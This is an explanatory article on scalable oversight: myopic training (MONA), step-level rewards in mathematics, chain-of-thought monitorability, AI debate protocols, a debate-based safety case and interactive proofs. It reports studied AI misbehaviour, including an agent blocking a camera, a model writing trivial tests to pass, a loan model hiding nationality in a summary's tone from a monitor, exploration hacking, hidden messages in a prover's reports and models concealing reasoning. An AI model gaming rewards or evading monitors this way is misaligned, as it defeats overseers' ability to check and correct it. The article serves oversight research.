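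Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three small environments. In the simplest, an agent on a grid is supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the round ends when it detects a block going in. The agent gets 1 point for each block and loses 0.01 for each move, so if it first uses a block to obstruct the camera, it can then push in two blocks and score almost twice as much. Obstructing the camera earns nothing at the time, but the agent learned to do it under ordinary reinforcement learning because of the points that came later. It didn't learn to do this with MONA. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's forecasts, the one-step agent did the task less reliably. But even with large errors, they found a somewhat longer planning horizon at which the agent did the task well without cheating.

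In the coding environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. The model earned a reward for writing valid and correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned a lower reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

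In the third environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the summary. Another model penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues made up the applications so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

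After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it reported "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the teacher's nationality to English, it wrote that the same margin "needs careful consideration". With MONA, the model got about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made little difference.

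The two training methods used identical rewards for each step, so scoring the steps did not by itself prevent the cheating. It mattered whether a step could earn credit for what came later. The monitor's penalty doesn't explain the cheating either. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it, probably because it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

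MONA doesn't help when a single bad step pleases the overseer. For example, a model can write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected output, or a chatbot can flatter the person rating its answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately.

MONA also limits what a system can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated the move poorly, so a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for systems whose results people may be unable to evaluate. They didn't recommend it for the much less capable systems of 2025.

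The overseer's approval has to be a forecast rather than a measurement of what happens later. In one version of the loan test, the researchers let a fixed model finish the task from each summary and used the resulting score as the approval. The agent still optimized only one step at a time, but it learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed model, so the cheating came back. Developers calculate many of the step scores they use in mathematics in a similar way.

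### Step scores in mathematics

Early experiments on process supervision used mathematics problems with known answers, so researchers could test whether judging the steps helped. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained language models on grade-school problems. Models trained with feedback on final answers and models trained with feedback on steps got similar numbers of answers wrong, but their reasoning differed. Feedback on final answers rewards a model for reaching the right number even when its reasoning is faulty. The best methods reduced the share of wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, they reduced the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. These methods used either feedback on steps or a reward model that had learned to imitate such feedback.

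*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer advantage for judging steps on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems as right, wrong or neutral. A reward model learned to predict these labels and scored each solution by multiplying together the probabilities that its steps were right. For each test problem, a language model wrote as many as 1,860 solutions, and the reward model picked one. Its choice was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for picking the most common answer. The researchers used the scores only to choose among finished solutions. Training the language model to maximize the scores would have been a harder test of the reward model.

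Collecting 800,000 labels is expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2024), by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, computes them instead. A model continues a solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. If 6 of 8 reach it, the step scores 0.75. The score estimates how likely that model is to reach the answer from the step, not whether the step is correct. It can be high for a wrong step that the model usually corrects later, or low for a correct step in a problem the model can't finish. Eight continuations is also a small sample, so a step from which half of all continuations would succeed still scores 0.75 or more about one time in seven.

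The larger problem is that computing these scores requires an answer key. Process supervision was supposed to help with tasks where nobody can check the result, and those tasks have no answer key. Farquhar and colleagues also rule out these scores for MONA, because the scores depend on what happens after the step.

By 2025 some developers had lost enthusiasm for step-level reward models. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that labels computed from continuations generally produced worse reward models than labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step-level reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 and reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the attempt was unsuccessful. It found that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that reliable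 labels are hard to get in large numbers, and that a system in training learns to exploit the reward model. For mathematics, DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers instead.

Checking the final answer doesn't help with proofs, because the problem already states the conclusion and only the reasoning is in doubt. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a judge model to read a whole proof, list its faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, starting with proofs that experts had scored. A judge rewarded only for matching the experts' scores could score a bad proof correctly while inventing its faults, so they trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. After they added the second model's marks to the judge's reward, the average mark for the judge's fault reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate.

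Shao and colleagues then used the judge's scores to train a model to write proofs, and also rewarded it for assessing its own proofs honestly. As the proofs got harder to mark, the researchers replaced the experts with many runs of the judge and its checker. A proof counted as correct if no run found a fault that the checker confirmed. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a contest for university students.

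This is process supervision without an answer key, and it evidently works well for competition proofs. But the experts' judgement still matters, because all the later training builds on it. If the judge and its checker both overlook the same kind of mistake, repeated runs won't reveal it, and the model that writes the proofs may learn to make that mistake.

### When every step looks right

A judge can be very accurate about individual steps and still approve a bad result. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent, all 100 are right only 37% of the time. For all 100 to be right 95% of the time, the mistake rate would have to be about one step in 2,000. In the contract with 400 passages, 99% accuracy on each passage would produce a document with no mistakes less than 2% of the time.

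An early mistake often does less damage in real work, because people notice it when something later goes wrong. A programmer, for example, runs the code and sees it crash. But the crash is a result, so the programmer is checking results again. A thirty-year forecast produces no such result until it is too late to correct the mistake.

Steps that are each fine on their own can also conflict, like contract passages that contradict each other. So someone also has to judge how the system divided the task and whether the pieces fit. Stuhlmüller and Byun treat dividing a task as another subtask for people to supervise. This is reasonable for a literature review, since researchers already know what a good one involves. It is harder for a new kind of problem, where the overseer may not notice that the plan leaves out something important.

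### Whether the written steps are the real ones

If every line of a proof follows from the lines before it, the proof is valid however the system found it. A loan decision is different, because the overseer reads the steps to find out why the system decided as it did. A sensible explanation is no use for that if it had nothing to do with the decision.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text that researchers call a chain of thought. Developers now rely on this text after training as well. In the post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that one AI agent typically monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI's tests indicate that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening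 faster than they had anticipated, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the post.

Monitoring works best when models have to write down hard reasoning, and increasingly they don't have to. AISI tested how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without any written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take six minutes or less. AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

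*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines where these two abilities come from. Initial training that makes models better at predicting text also makes them better at reasoning without writing, as do some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Developers can't easily avoid this, because the main aim of initial training is to make models better at predicting text.

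Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed a partial answer to hidden reasoning: limit how much a system computes out of sight and how much unreadable information passes between its parts. Short subtasks would leave less room for reasoning that nobody sees. However, a model that can do work that would take a student 40 minutes without writing anything down can do a lot of unseen reasoning in one short subtask. Readable text isn't a complete safeguard either. In the loan test, the decision depended only on a summary that anyone could read, but its tone still conveyed the applicant's nationality.

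## Debate, in which an opponent looks for the error

A lawyer without time to read a 400-passage contract could still read one passage if someone pointed out the right one. In AI safety via debate, one AI system, the prover, defends an answer, and a rival system, the opponent, attacks it. A judge decides which of them won, and developers train both systems to win. The opponent should therefore show where the answer is weak, so that the overseer only has to settle small questions, however large the task is.

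*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate and illustrated it with a question about where to go on vacation. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one system has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind.

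Each reply in the debate over Alaska and Bali has to answer the one before it, so the debate follows a single line of argument and stays short instead of listing everything that matters about the two places. If the side arguing for Alaska switched to Hawaii, it would lose, because it would have conceded that Bali is better than Alaska. A full justification would branch into every point and counterpoint, but Irving and colleagues argue that when both sides are strong, one line through it is good evidence about the rest. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves of Go professionals can still get a good idea of which of two professionals is better by seeing who wins.

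All this depends on their central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as something to test, and much of the later theory is about when it holds.

### What two players and a fast judge can settle

The claim that White has a forced win in chess says that there is a move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is a further move for White, and so on until White has won. As a formula:

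∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the moves, and H is a quick check of who won the finished game. The formula already describes a two-player game in which the prover chooses White's moves, the opponent chooses Black's, and the judge looks only at the end. If both play perfectly, the prover wins exactly when White has a forced win, so one game settles a claim about all possible games.

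Irving and colleagues point out that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE in the same way. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. It contains all of NP and, most theorists believe, much more.

For example, a computation that uses 300 bits of memory can be in 2³⁰⁰ different states, or about 10⁹⁰. If it ran for more steps than that, it would return to an earlier state and loop forever. Suppose the prover claims that the computation ends with the answer yes. The judge can't rerun it, so the prover states what the memory contained halfway through. The claim now has two halves, that the computation gets from the start to this midpoint and that it gets from the midpoint to the end. The opponent chooses the half it disputes, the prover states the midpoint of that half,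 and they continue. After 300 rounds, only a single step is left, and the judge checks it.

If the original claim is true, the prover can state the real contents of the memory every time, and the opponent never has a false half to choose. If the claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint the prover invents, so the opponent can keep choosing a false half until it reaches a false step. Conversely, a computer can work out who wins any debate of this kind by trying the lines of play one after another, with only enough memory for the current line. Debates of reasonable length between perfect players, with a fast judge, can therefore settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

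Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below one million, of which there are 78,498. If the prover claims that there are 78,500, it must also say how many are in each half of the range. The two numbers have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the prover must split that half in the same way. After about 20 halvings, the players disagree about one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

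The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how many bits a judge must read. In one of their protocols, the prover writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the opponent gives the address of a wrong result. The judge reads the address, the operation's two inputs and its output. For a computation with m operations, that comes to log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 43 bits for a trillion operations. If every bit of a million-bit question matters, the judge must read at least about 20 bits, because 20 one-bit readings can direct the judge to only about a million different places.

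These results assume the players have unlimited computing power. In the prime debate, the opponent has to know which half contains the false count, so it must be able to count the primes itself. Irving and colleagues call the link to PSPACE an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all such problems.

### One bad passage in a long contract

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate, a form of debate for players with realistic limits on computing power. An honest player has to do only a little more work than the task requires, even against a dishonest player with no such limits, and the judge does far less work than either player.

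Checking each passage and each pair of passages in the 400-passage contract takes 80,200 questions. The prover writes down the answer it expects a lawyer to give to each one. The opponent reads the answers and names one that it thinks is wrong, such as the answer that passages 31 and 212 are compatible. A lawyer then answers only that question, instead of all 80,200, by comparing the two passages. If they conflict, the opponent wins, and if they don't, the prover wins.

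Both systems predict the lawyer's answers from what they learned about human judgement in training, so the other predictions take computing time but no human attention. If the contract is good, the opponent has no wrong answer to point to, and a false accusation will lose. If it is bad, an honest opponent can find the fault just by going through the prover's work. Without an opponent, a single prover can't in general show that its work is correct, because the usual proof methods fail when human judgement is a black box. To stop the prover from changing its answers once it knows which one is being challenged, the protocol lets the opponent cross-examine it by questioning separate copies that can't communicate.

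People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let judgements be random. Suppose the task is to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The prover leaves out one study and says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the opponent objects, a sample of people judge the study, and the prover wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

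Small errors of this kind can add up over a long task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this danger with a number K, which limits how far the probability of the final answer can move for a given change in the probabilities of the individual judgements. The number of people the protocol has to ask grows with K², not with the length of the task, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, it is about 20 million even when K is 1, though a tighter analysis would presumably bring this down.

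A more basic limit is that the prover must write out all its reasoning in a form that a person with enough time and care could check in full. Reasoning about a long contract qualifies, because a patient lawyer could in principle check all of it, but a claim of a forced win in chess doesn't, nor does a conclusion that a system reached in a way it can't explain in terms people can follow.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

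When the reasoning is too long to write out, the prover has to break the question down during the debate, and the opponent has to choose a part to attack without seeing all the reasoning that supports it. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments that tested such debates with human debaters and judges. Many of the questions were physics problems, such as ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

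The debaters found many ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what the statement meant. For AI debaters, the researchers' remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement. The other side could then question the copy, which would have no record of the rest of the debate.

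They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a false argument made of many plausible steps, in which no participant can locate the error. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't say where the argument fails.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test can show that the number has smaller factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that no factor is below some number X and that none is above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false. But knowing which one to attack at every stage would amount to factoring the number, and an opponent that guesses has essentially no chance of reaching a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, since it looks so different from an honest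 proof, but the physics arguments were much harder to tell apart.

They describe how to build such arguments. A debater defending an answer picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, then repeats the procedure many times. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has many false but plausible claims to build on. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false, so questioning the debater won't reveal them.

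An honest debater who can't find the error in a dishonest argument can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument. If one step in 10,000 is false and the judge checks 100 at random, the judge will find nothing wrong 99% of the time, so the argument will look the same as an honest one. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Some honest physics arguments had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim for the honest side to win.

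An opponent with unlimited computing power could find the false step, so the theorem about PSPACE still holds. Real opponents have limited computing power, so the guarantee fails for them. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it is wrong only when it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. An expert with years of experience can be rightly confident of something without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

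Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem because the opponent can read every step, but this is exactly why it can't handle larger arguments.

### Estimates instead of accusations

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the prover breaks its claim into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true and doesn't have to locate the false step.

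Suppose an argument depends on 100 subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each a 99% probability of being true. The prover can't show that any particular estimate is wrong without knowing where the flaw is, so a flaw it can't find doesn't help it against well-chosen estimates. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the paper behind the post, makes this precise with computational indistinguishability, a term from cryptography which means that nobody with the available computing power can tell two things apart.

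However, a real estimator can easily be off by the one percentage point between 99% and 100%. The protocol therefore requires stability, meaning that very small changes in the estimated probabilities must not change the conclusion. An argument that needs all 100 subclaims to be true isn't stable, because small doubts about each one add up. The same doubts hardly affect the conclusion if the argument needs only a majority of the subclaims and well over half are likely to be true.

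When an argument isn't stable, the protocol gives no answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Barnes replied to the post that the technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. The protocol removes the advantage of an obfuscated argument, but it doesn't make a fragile honest argument stable. It would probably give no answer for the honest physics arguments, in which a judge had to be 99% sure of individual claims.

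*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out two gaps in the guarantee. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and it ensures only that the estimator has some winning reply to each dishonest strategy. That reply may depend on the strategy in a complicated way, so training may have trouble finding it.

### How much one wrong claim can matter

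Li and colleagues replaced the estimates with random checks. In their example, the prover says that an assumption in a statistical study is justified because most published papers in the field support it, and reports that two thirds of them do.

If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it. The prover listed two thirds as supporting, so it must have misreported at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. An opponent that picks one of the listed papers at random will find a misreported one with probability at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4. Eleven random picks will include a misreported paper more than 95% of the time, whether the field has a hundred papers or a million.

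Now suppose the prover reports that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim. A single misreported paper among the 50 would reverse the majority. A random pick from the 50 finds it with probability 1/50, and the opponent can be sure only by checking them all. The protocol therefore lets the opponent object that the argument is too sensitive, and the prover loses.

The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. It is the smallest total weight that can be divided among the subclaims, with no negative weights, so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. If the conclusion is false and the opponent picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, the chance of finding a false one is at least 1/ρ. For the two-thirds majority, ρ is 4. For 50 papers out of 99, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. For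 a contract in which all 400 passages must be acceptable, ρ is 400.

The opponent only has to know how the subclaims support the conclusion, not which of them are false. An honest prover always wins on any question it can break down without exceeding the limit on ρ.

Often a subclaim is too hard to judge, so the prover has to break it down further. With d levels, the chance that random picks lead from a false conclusion to a false claim at the bottom is at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that chance is at least one in 1,024, and about 3,100 runs are enough to catch the prover 95% of the time. If each claim is split into 99 subclaims at every level, checking everything would mean judging about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. But if ρ is 50, the guaranteed chance falls to one in 312.5 million, which is too low for the method to be practical.

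Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is an oracle that nobody can inspect. If the questions at the bottom are all different, a checker has to ask at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions to be right 95% of the time, even if it sees the whole argument and has an honest opponent's help. However the checker spreads its questions, it is unlikely to ask about some set of claims that would reverse the conclusion if they were false, so it would probably miss the error. The count includes questions that the opponent answers by predicting human judgement, so a well-informed opponent can save people time only by doing that work itself.

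Getting around this bound would require either some knowledge of how people reach their judgements or a way to use the opponent's ability to solve the problem. Li and colleagues don't see how anyone could read the "code" of human judgement, but they leave open whether some weaker assumption would help.

The paper treats the ban on sensitive arguments as natural, because people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. That seems right for social science, but it doesn't help with the contract, which is fragile by nature. Doubly-efficient debate can handle the contract because the opponent goes through all of it.

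### An opponent that can find the flaw and wants to

All these schemes reduce the judge's work by having the opponent do the checking. The opponent has to read everything in doubly-efficient debate, and has to make well-calibrated estimates or enough random picks in the later protocols. It also has to report what it finds. The proofs assume a player that follows the honest strategy, which includes reporting, but developers have to train such a player.

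Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would need to show in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their example, an AI agent does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The developer has to defend four claims: that training has made the agent good at debate, that being good at debate means giving correct answers most of the time, that the agent will keep giving correct answers most of the time once it is in use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

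The main threat to the claim about training is exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain winning moves so that training can't reinforce them. An opponent might never mention a type of flaw that it prefers to keep hidden, even though mentioning it would win debates. In the sketch, one model plays both sides, so the prover and the opponent could both have this preference. One possible test is to freeze the prover and train the opponent further. If the prover's score hardly drops, the earlier opponent was probably not holding back a strong attack. Buhl and colleagues have other ideas, including tools that examine a model's internals, but they don't know how to get a reliable guarantee and call this a major gap.

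Debate favours correct answers only if obfuscated arguments are not a winning strategy, the arguments that matter are stable, and the judges are good enough. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to cancel out over training, but not systematic ones, such as a weakness for emotional appeals. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They also say that people or systems may know some truths only from seeing many examples, in which case no chain of argument would establish them. A researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running may be like this.

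To keep the agent honest once it is in use, developers would continue to hold debates about its work and train it on the results. A few bad actions get through before the next round of training, so this suits only settings where a few can't do much harm. Buhl and colleagues imagine the agent working for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The developers use the paper only if it survives a series of debates. Even with these precautions, Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines.

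### Correct answers that serve another purpose

A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with a slanted picture. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the prover has plenty of true evidence to choose from. It picks the evidence that suggests the owners neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. The opponent can't object that the bridge is safe or that the evidence is false.

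Holland and colleagues studied a mathematical version of this in doubly-efficient debate. The prover must report a probability at each step, and the opponent tolerates small differences because its own estimates aren't exact. A prover with a hidden message can shift every report slightly up or down, depending on the message. If the shift is small enough, it barely affects the prover's chance of winning. But the information that gets through grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the whole message has been sent. So a prover can make up for shifts ten times smaller by using a hundred times as many steps.

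Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over a run of recent reports. Averaging 100 reports can reveal a shift one tenth as large as before. A prover that keeps up a shift of that size then wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest prover with a true claim wins at least three in five. However, the judge must do more work, and shifts that change direction could cancel out in the average. The remedy also depends on having a correct probability to compare each report with, and nobody has a comparable standard for which true facts about a bridge a prover ought to mention.

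A similar problem arises when a task has many acceptable answers. Suppose a company asks a system to draft a hundred supply contracts, each of which could use any of several fair delivery clauses. The system could always choose the clause that best suited one supplier and still pass every debate about whether the clause was acceptable. Together, these choices might favour that supplier considerably.

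Buhl and colleagues worry about the same thing in research, where errors could be harmless individually but harmful together. They were working on a response called unexploitable search, which Pfau and Irving took up in 2025. It aims to stop a system from using its choice among acceptable answers for a purpose of its own. Choosing at random would prevent this, but it requires a list of the acceptable answers, which nobody has for most tasks. Without a list, the overseer has to state the objective more fully by saying more about which acceptable answers are better.

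### Teaching a system through debate

Most debate theory studies whether a judge can check an answer when both players already know how to play. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that debate is also supposed to teach the systems what the right answers are. Training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists.

Debate has been studied with systems that don't know the judge's standards at first. In each round, one system, the prover, proposes an answer to a new question, the two systems argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The systems never see the right answer, so a prover that loses can't be sure whether its answer was wrong or its argument was bad.

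In one example, a prover answers the same yes-or-no question repeatedly and can support its answer with either a sound argument or an unsound one. The judge reaches the right verdict whenever the prover uses the sound argument, whatever the opponent says, but believes the opponent when the prover uses the unsound one. Suppose the prover starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument, as it will one time in four if it chooses at random. If the opponent agrees with it, the prover wins every round and stays wrong forever. If the opponent always objects, the prover makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

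If developers rate opponents by how often they lose to the strongest possible prover, every opponent gets the same rating, because they all lose every time. The rating therefore doesn't favor opponents that object, though it may seem obvious that they should. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the rounds that the opponent could have won. An opponent trained to win more often would probably learn to object in this simple case anyway, so the example mainly shows that a natural definition of a good opponent can fail to distinguish better opponents from worse ones.

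Even with the better definition, rivalry can slow learning. Lechner and colleagues construct a problem in which opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters that cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers explore cooperative training. But cooperation would require systems that try to learn the right answers, and developers chose rivals because they couldn't assume that.

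A judge's wrong verdicts can lead to many more mistakes, even when the debaters cooperate. For any number d, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem on which the best predictable strategy makes at most d mistakes with a reliable judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k times d. For a system that learns in the ordinary way, by seeing the right answer after each guess, mistakes grow roughly as k + √(kd) + d. If d is 20 and k is 100, ignoring constant factors, this is about 165 mistakes for ordinary learning and 2,000 for debate.

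This makes it harder to rely on judges' random mistakes cancelling out, as Buhl and colleagues expect. Even when wrong verdicts are random, as in another of the constructed problems, debaters make an average of at least one and a half mistakes for each wrong verdict. Lechner and colleagues designed these problems to be difficult, so wrong verdicts may do much less harm in ordinary tasks. But a developer can't tell from the prover's win rate alone, because a prover that has learned from wrong verdicts may keep winning with wrong answers.

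## Proofs from a single untrusted AI

Debate needs a rival that can find errors and will report them. Chen and colleagues point out that an overseer may not have one, because two AI models can differ in ability and neither may be inclined to tell the truth. With a single prover, the overseer wouldn't depend on a rival. The judge would be a simple trusted program that can ask a person a few questions. For purely mathematical claims, theorists have known for over thirty years how to check a single untrusted prover. Their method fails when the claim depends on human judgement, but in 2026 researchers got part of it to work for such claims.

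### How one prover can convince a weak judge

Suppose a prover claims that the formula "x or y", where x and y can each be true or false, is true in all four possible cases. It is actually true in three. A judge could check the claim by trying all four cases, but a formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ cases, too many to try.

The judge can instead turn the logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which is x + y − xy. These are polynomials, so the judge can also put in numbers other than 0 and 1. To keep the numbers small, the judge and the prover use only remainders after division by a prime, here 101. With this arithmetic, the 101 remainders form a finite field.

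The judge first asks for the sum of x + y − xy over y = 0 and y = 1, as a polynomial in x. The correct answer is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. The prover claimed a total of 4, so it has to send a different polynomial, such as 2x + 1. The judge then picks a random value for x, say 37, where the correct polynomial gives 38 and the false one gives 75. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the prover's answer is still wrong for at least 100 of the 101 values the judge could have picked.

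The prover now has to defend the claim that the sum is 75 when x is 37. It sends a polynomial in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 75, such as y + 37. The judge picks a random value for y, say 20, and evaluates the original formula itself. The remainder of 37 + 20 − 37 × 20 is 24, but the prover's polynomial gives 57, so the judge rejects the claim.

A lying prover succeeds here with probability at most 2/101. With 300 variables and polynomials of degree at most 10, the bound is 3,000 divided by the prime, so a 20-digit prime keeps the probability below one in 10¹⁵. The judge does 300 short rounds of arithmetic instead of going through all 2³⁰⁰ cases.

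The same method works for claims such as "White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, …". "For every" becomes a product of two values, and "there is" becomes the expression for "or". The degrees can double at each step, so the full protocol has extra rounds to reduce them. With these rounds, one prover can convince a fast judge of any true claim in PSPACE, the same class of problems that two debaters can settle. Adi Shamir published this theorem in 1992 as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that one prover can settle by interactive proof. The prover in Shamir's theorem may need unlimited computing power, but Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum later designed proofs for a large class of computations in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time.

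### Why human judgement doesn't fit

At the end of the exchange, the judge had to evaluate "37 or 20". This expression has no meaning in logic, but the judge could evaluate it because the formula had been written as arithmetic.

Suppose the formula includes a lawyer's verdict on each of a contract's 400 passages, with the passage number written as nine binary digits. The judge would eventually have to ask the lawyer about a passage whose first binary digit is 37, which doesn't exist. Mathematicians can still define the correct answer. Nine binary digits allow 512 numbers, and if the verdicts for the 112 unused numbers are set to 0, exactly one polynomial of degree at most one in each digit fits all 512 values. But its value at a random point is a weighted sum of the lawyer's verdicts, so the judge would need all 400 to calculate it, which is the work the proof was supposed to avoid.

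A trusted oracle that could answer questions at such points would remove the difficulty. Chen and colleagues show that the judge would then need to ask only one question. They suggest that the oracle could be a database converted into a polynomial, but someone the judge trusts would have to convert it, and people can't convert their own judgement.

A proof result relativizes if it still holds when everyone may consult an arbitrary oracle. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize, and the corresponding theorem for debate does, because the judge in a debate only ever asks about real passages or finished games. The alignment team at AISI therefore proposed a rule of thumb, which Chen and colleagues quote: an interactive proof result has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This changes how many provers an overseer needs:

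| Class of problems | Without an oracle | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP, where solutions can be exponentially long | Two provers that can't communicate | Two competing provers, each open to questioning by the other and by the judge |
| RE, where a computer can eventually confirm any yes | Two provers that share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers with pointers into a table of unlimited size |

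The last row is of theoretical interest only, since no real system has unlimited memory.

Someone may find a useful method that breaks the rule, and the rule doesn't apply when the objective is fully mathematical. A result that relativizes can still be useless in practice. An oracle that everyone can consult represents what people can judge but can't explain, but it doesn't represent what an AI system can't work out. This is why obfuscated arguments make some debates fail even though the theorem about debate relativizes.

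### When every judgement matters

A weaker goal would be a proof for tasks that are already feasible, in which the judge merely consults people less often than the task itself requires. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that even this is impossible in general. (ROM stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random but fixed.)

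The contract example shows why. Suppose that one passage, at a random place among the 400, is bad, and that the judge asks a lawyer about at most 20 passages. The dishonest prover behaves as an honest prover would if the lawyer had approved everything, so the exchange is identical to an honest one about a good contract until the judge asks about the bad passage. The judge asks about that passage at most 5% of the time. So if honest provers with good contracts always succeed, this dishonest one succeeds at least 95% of the time.

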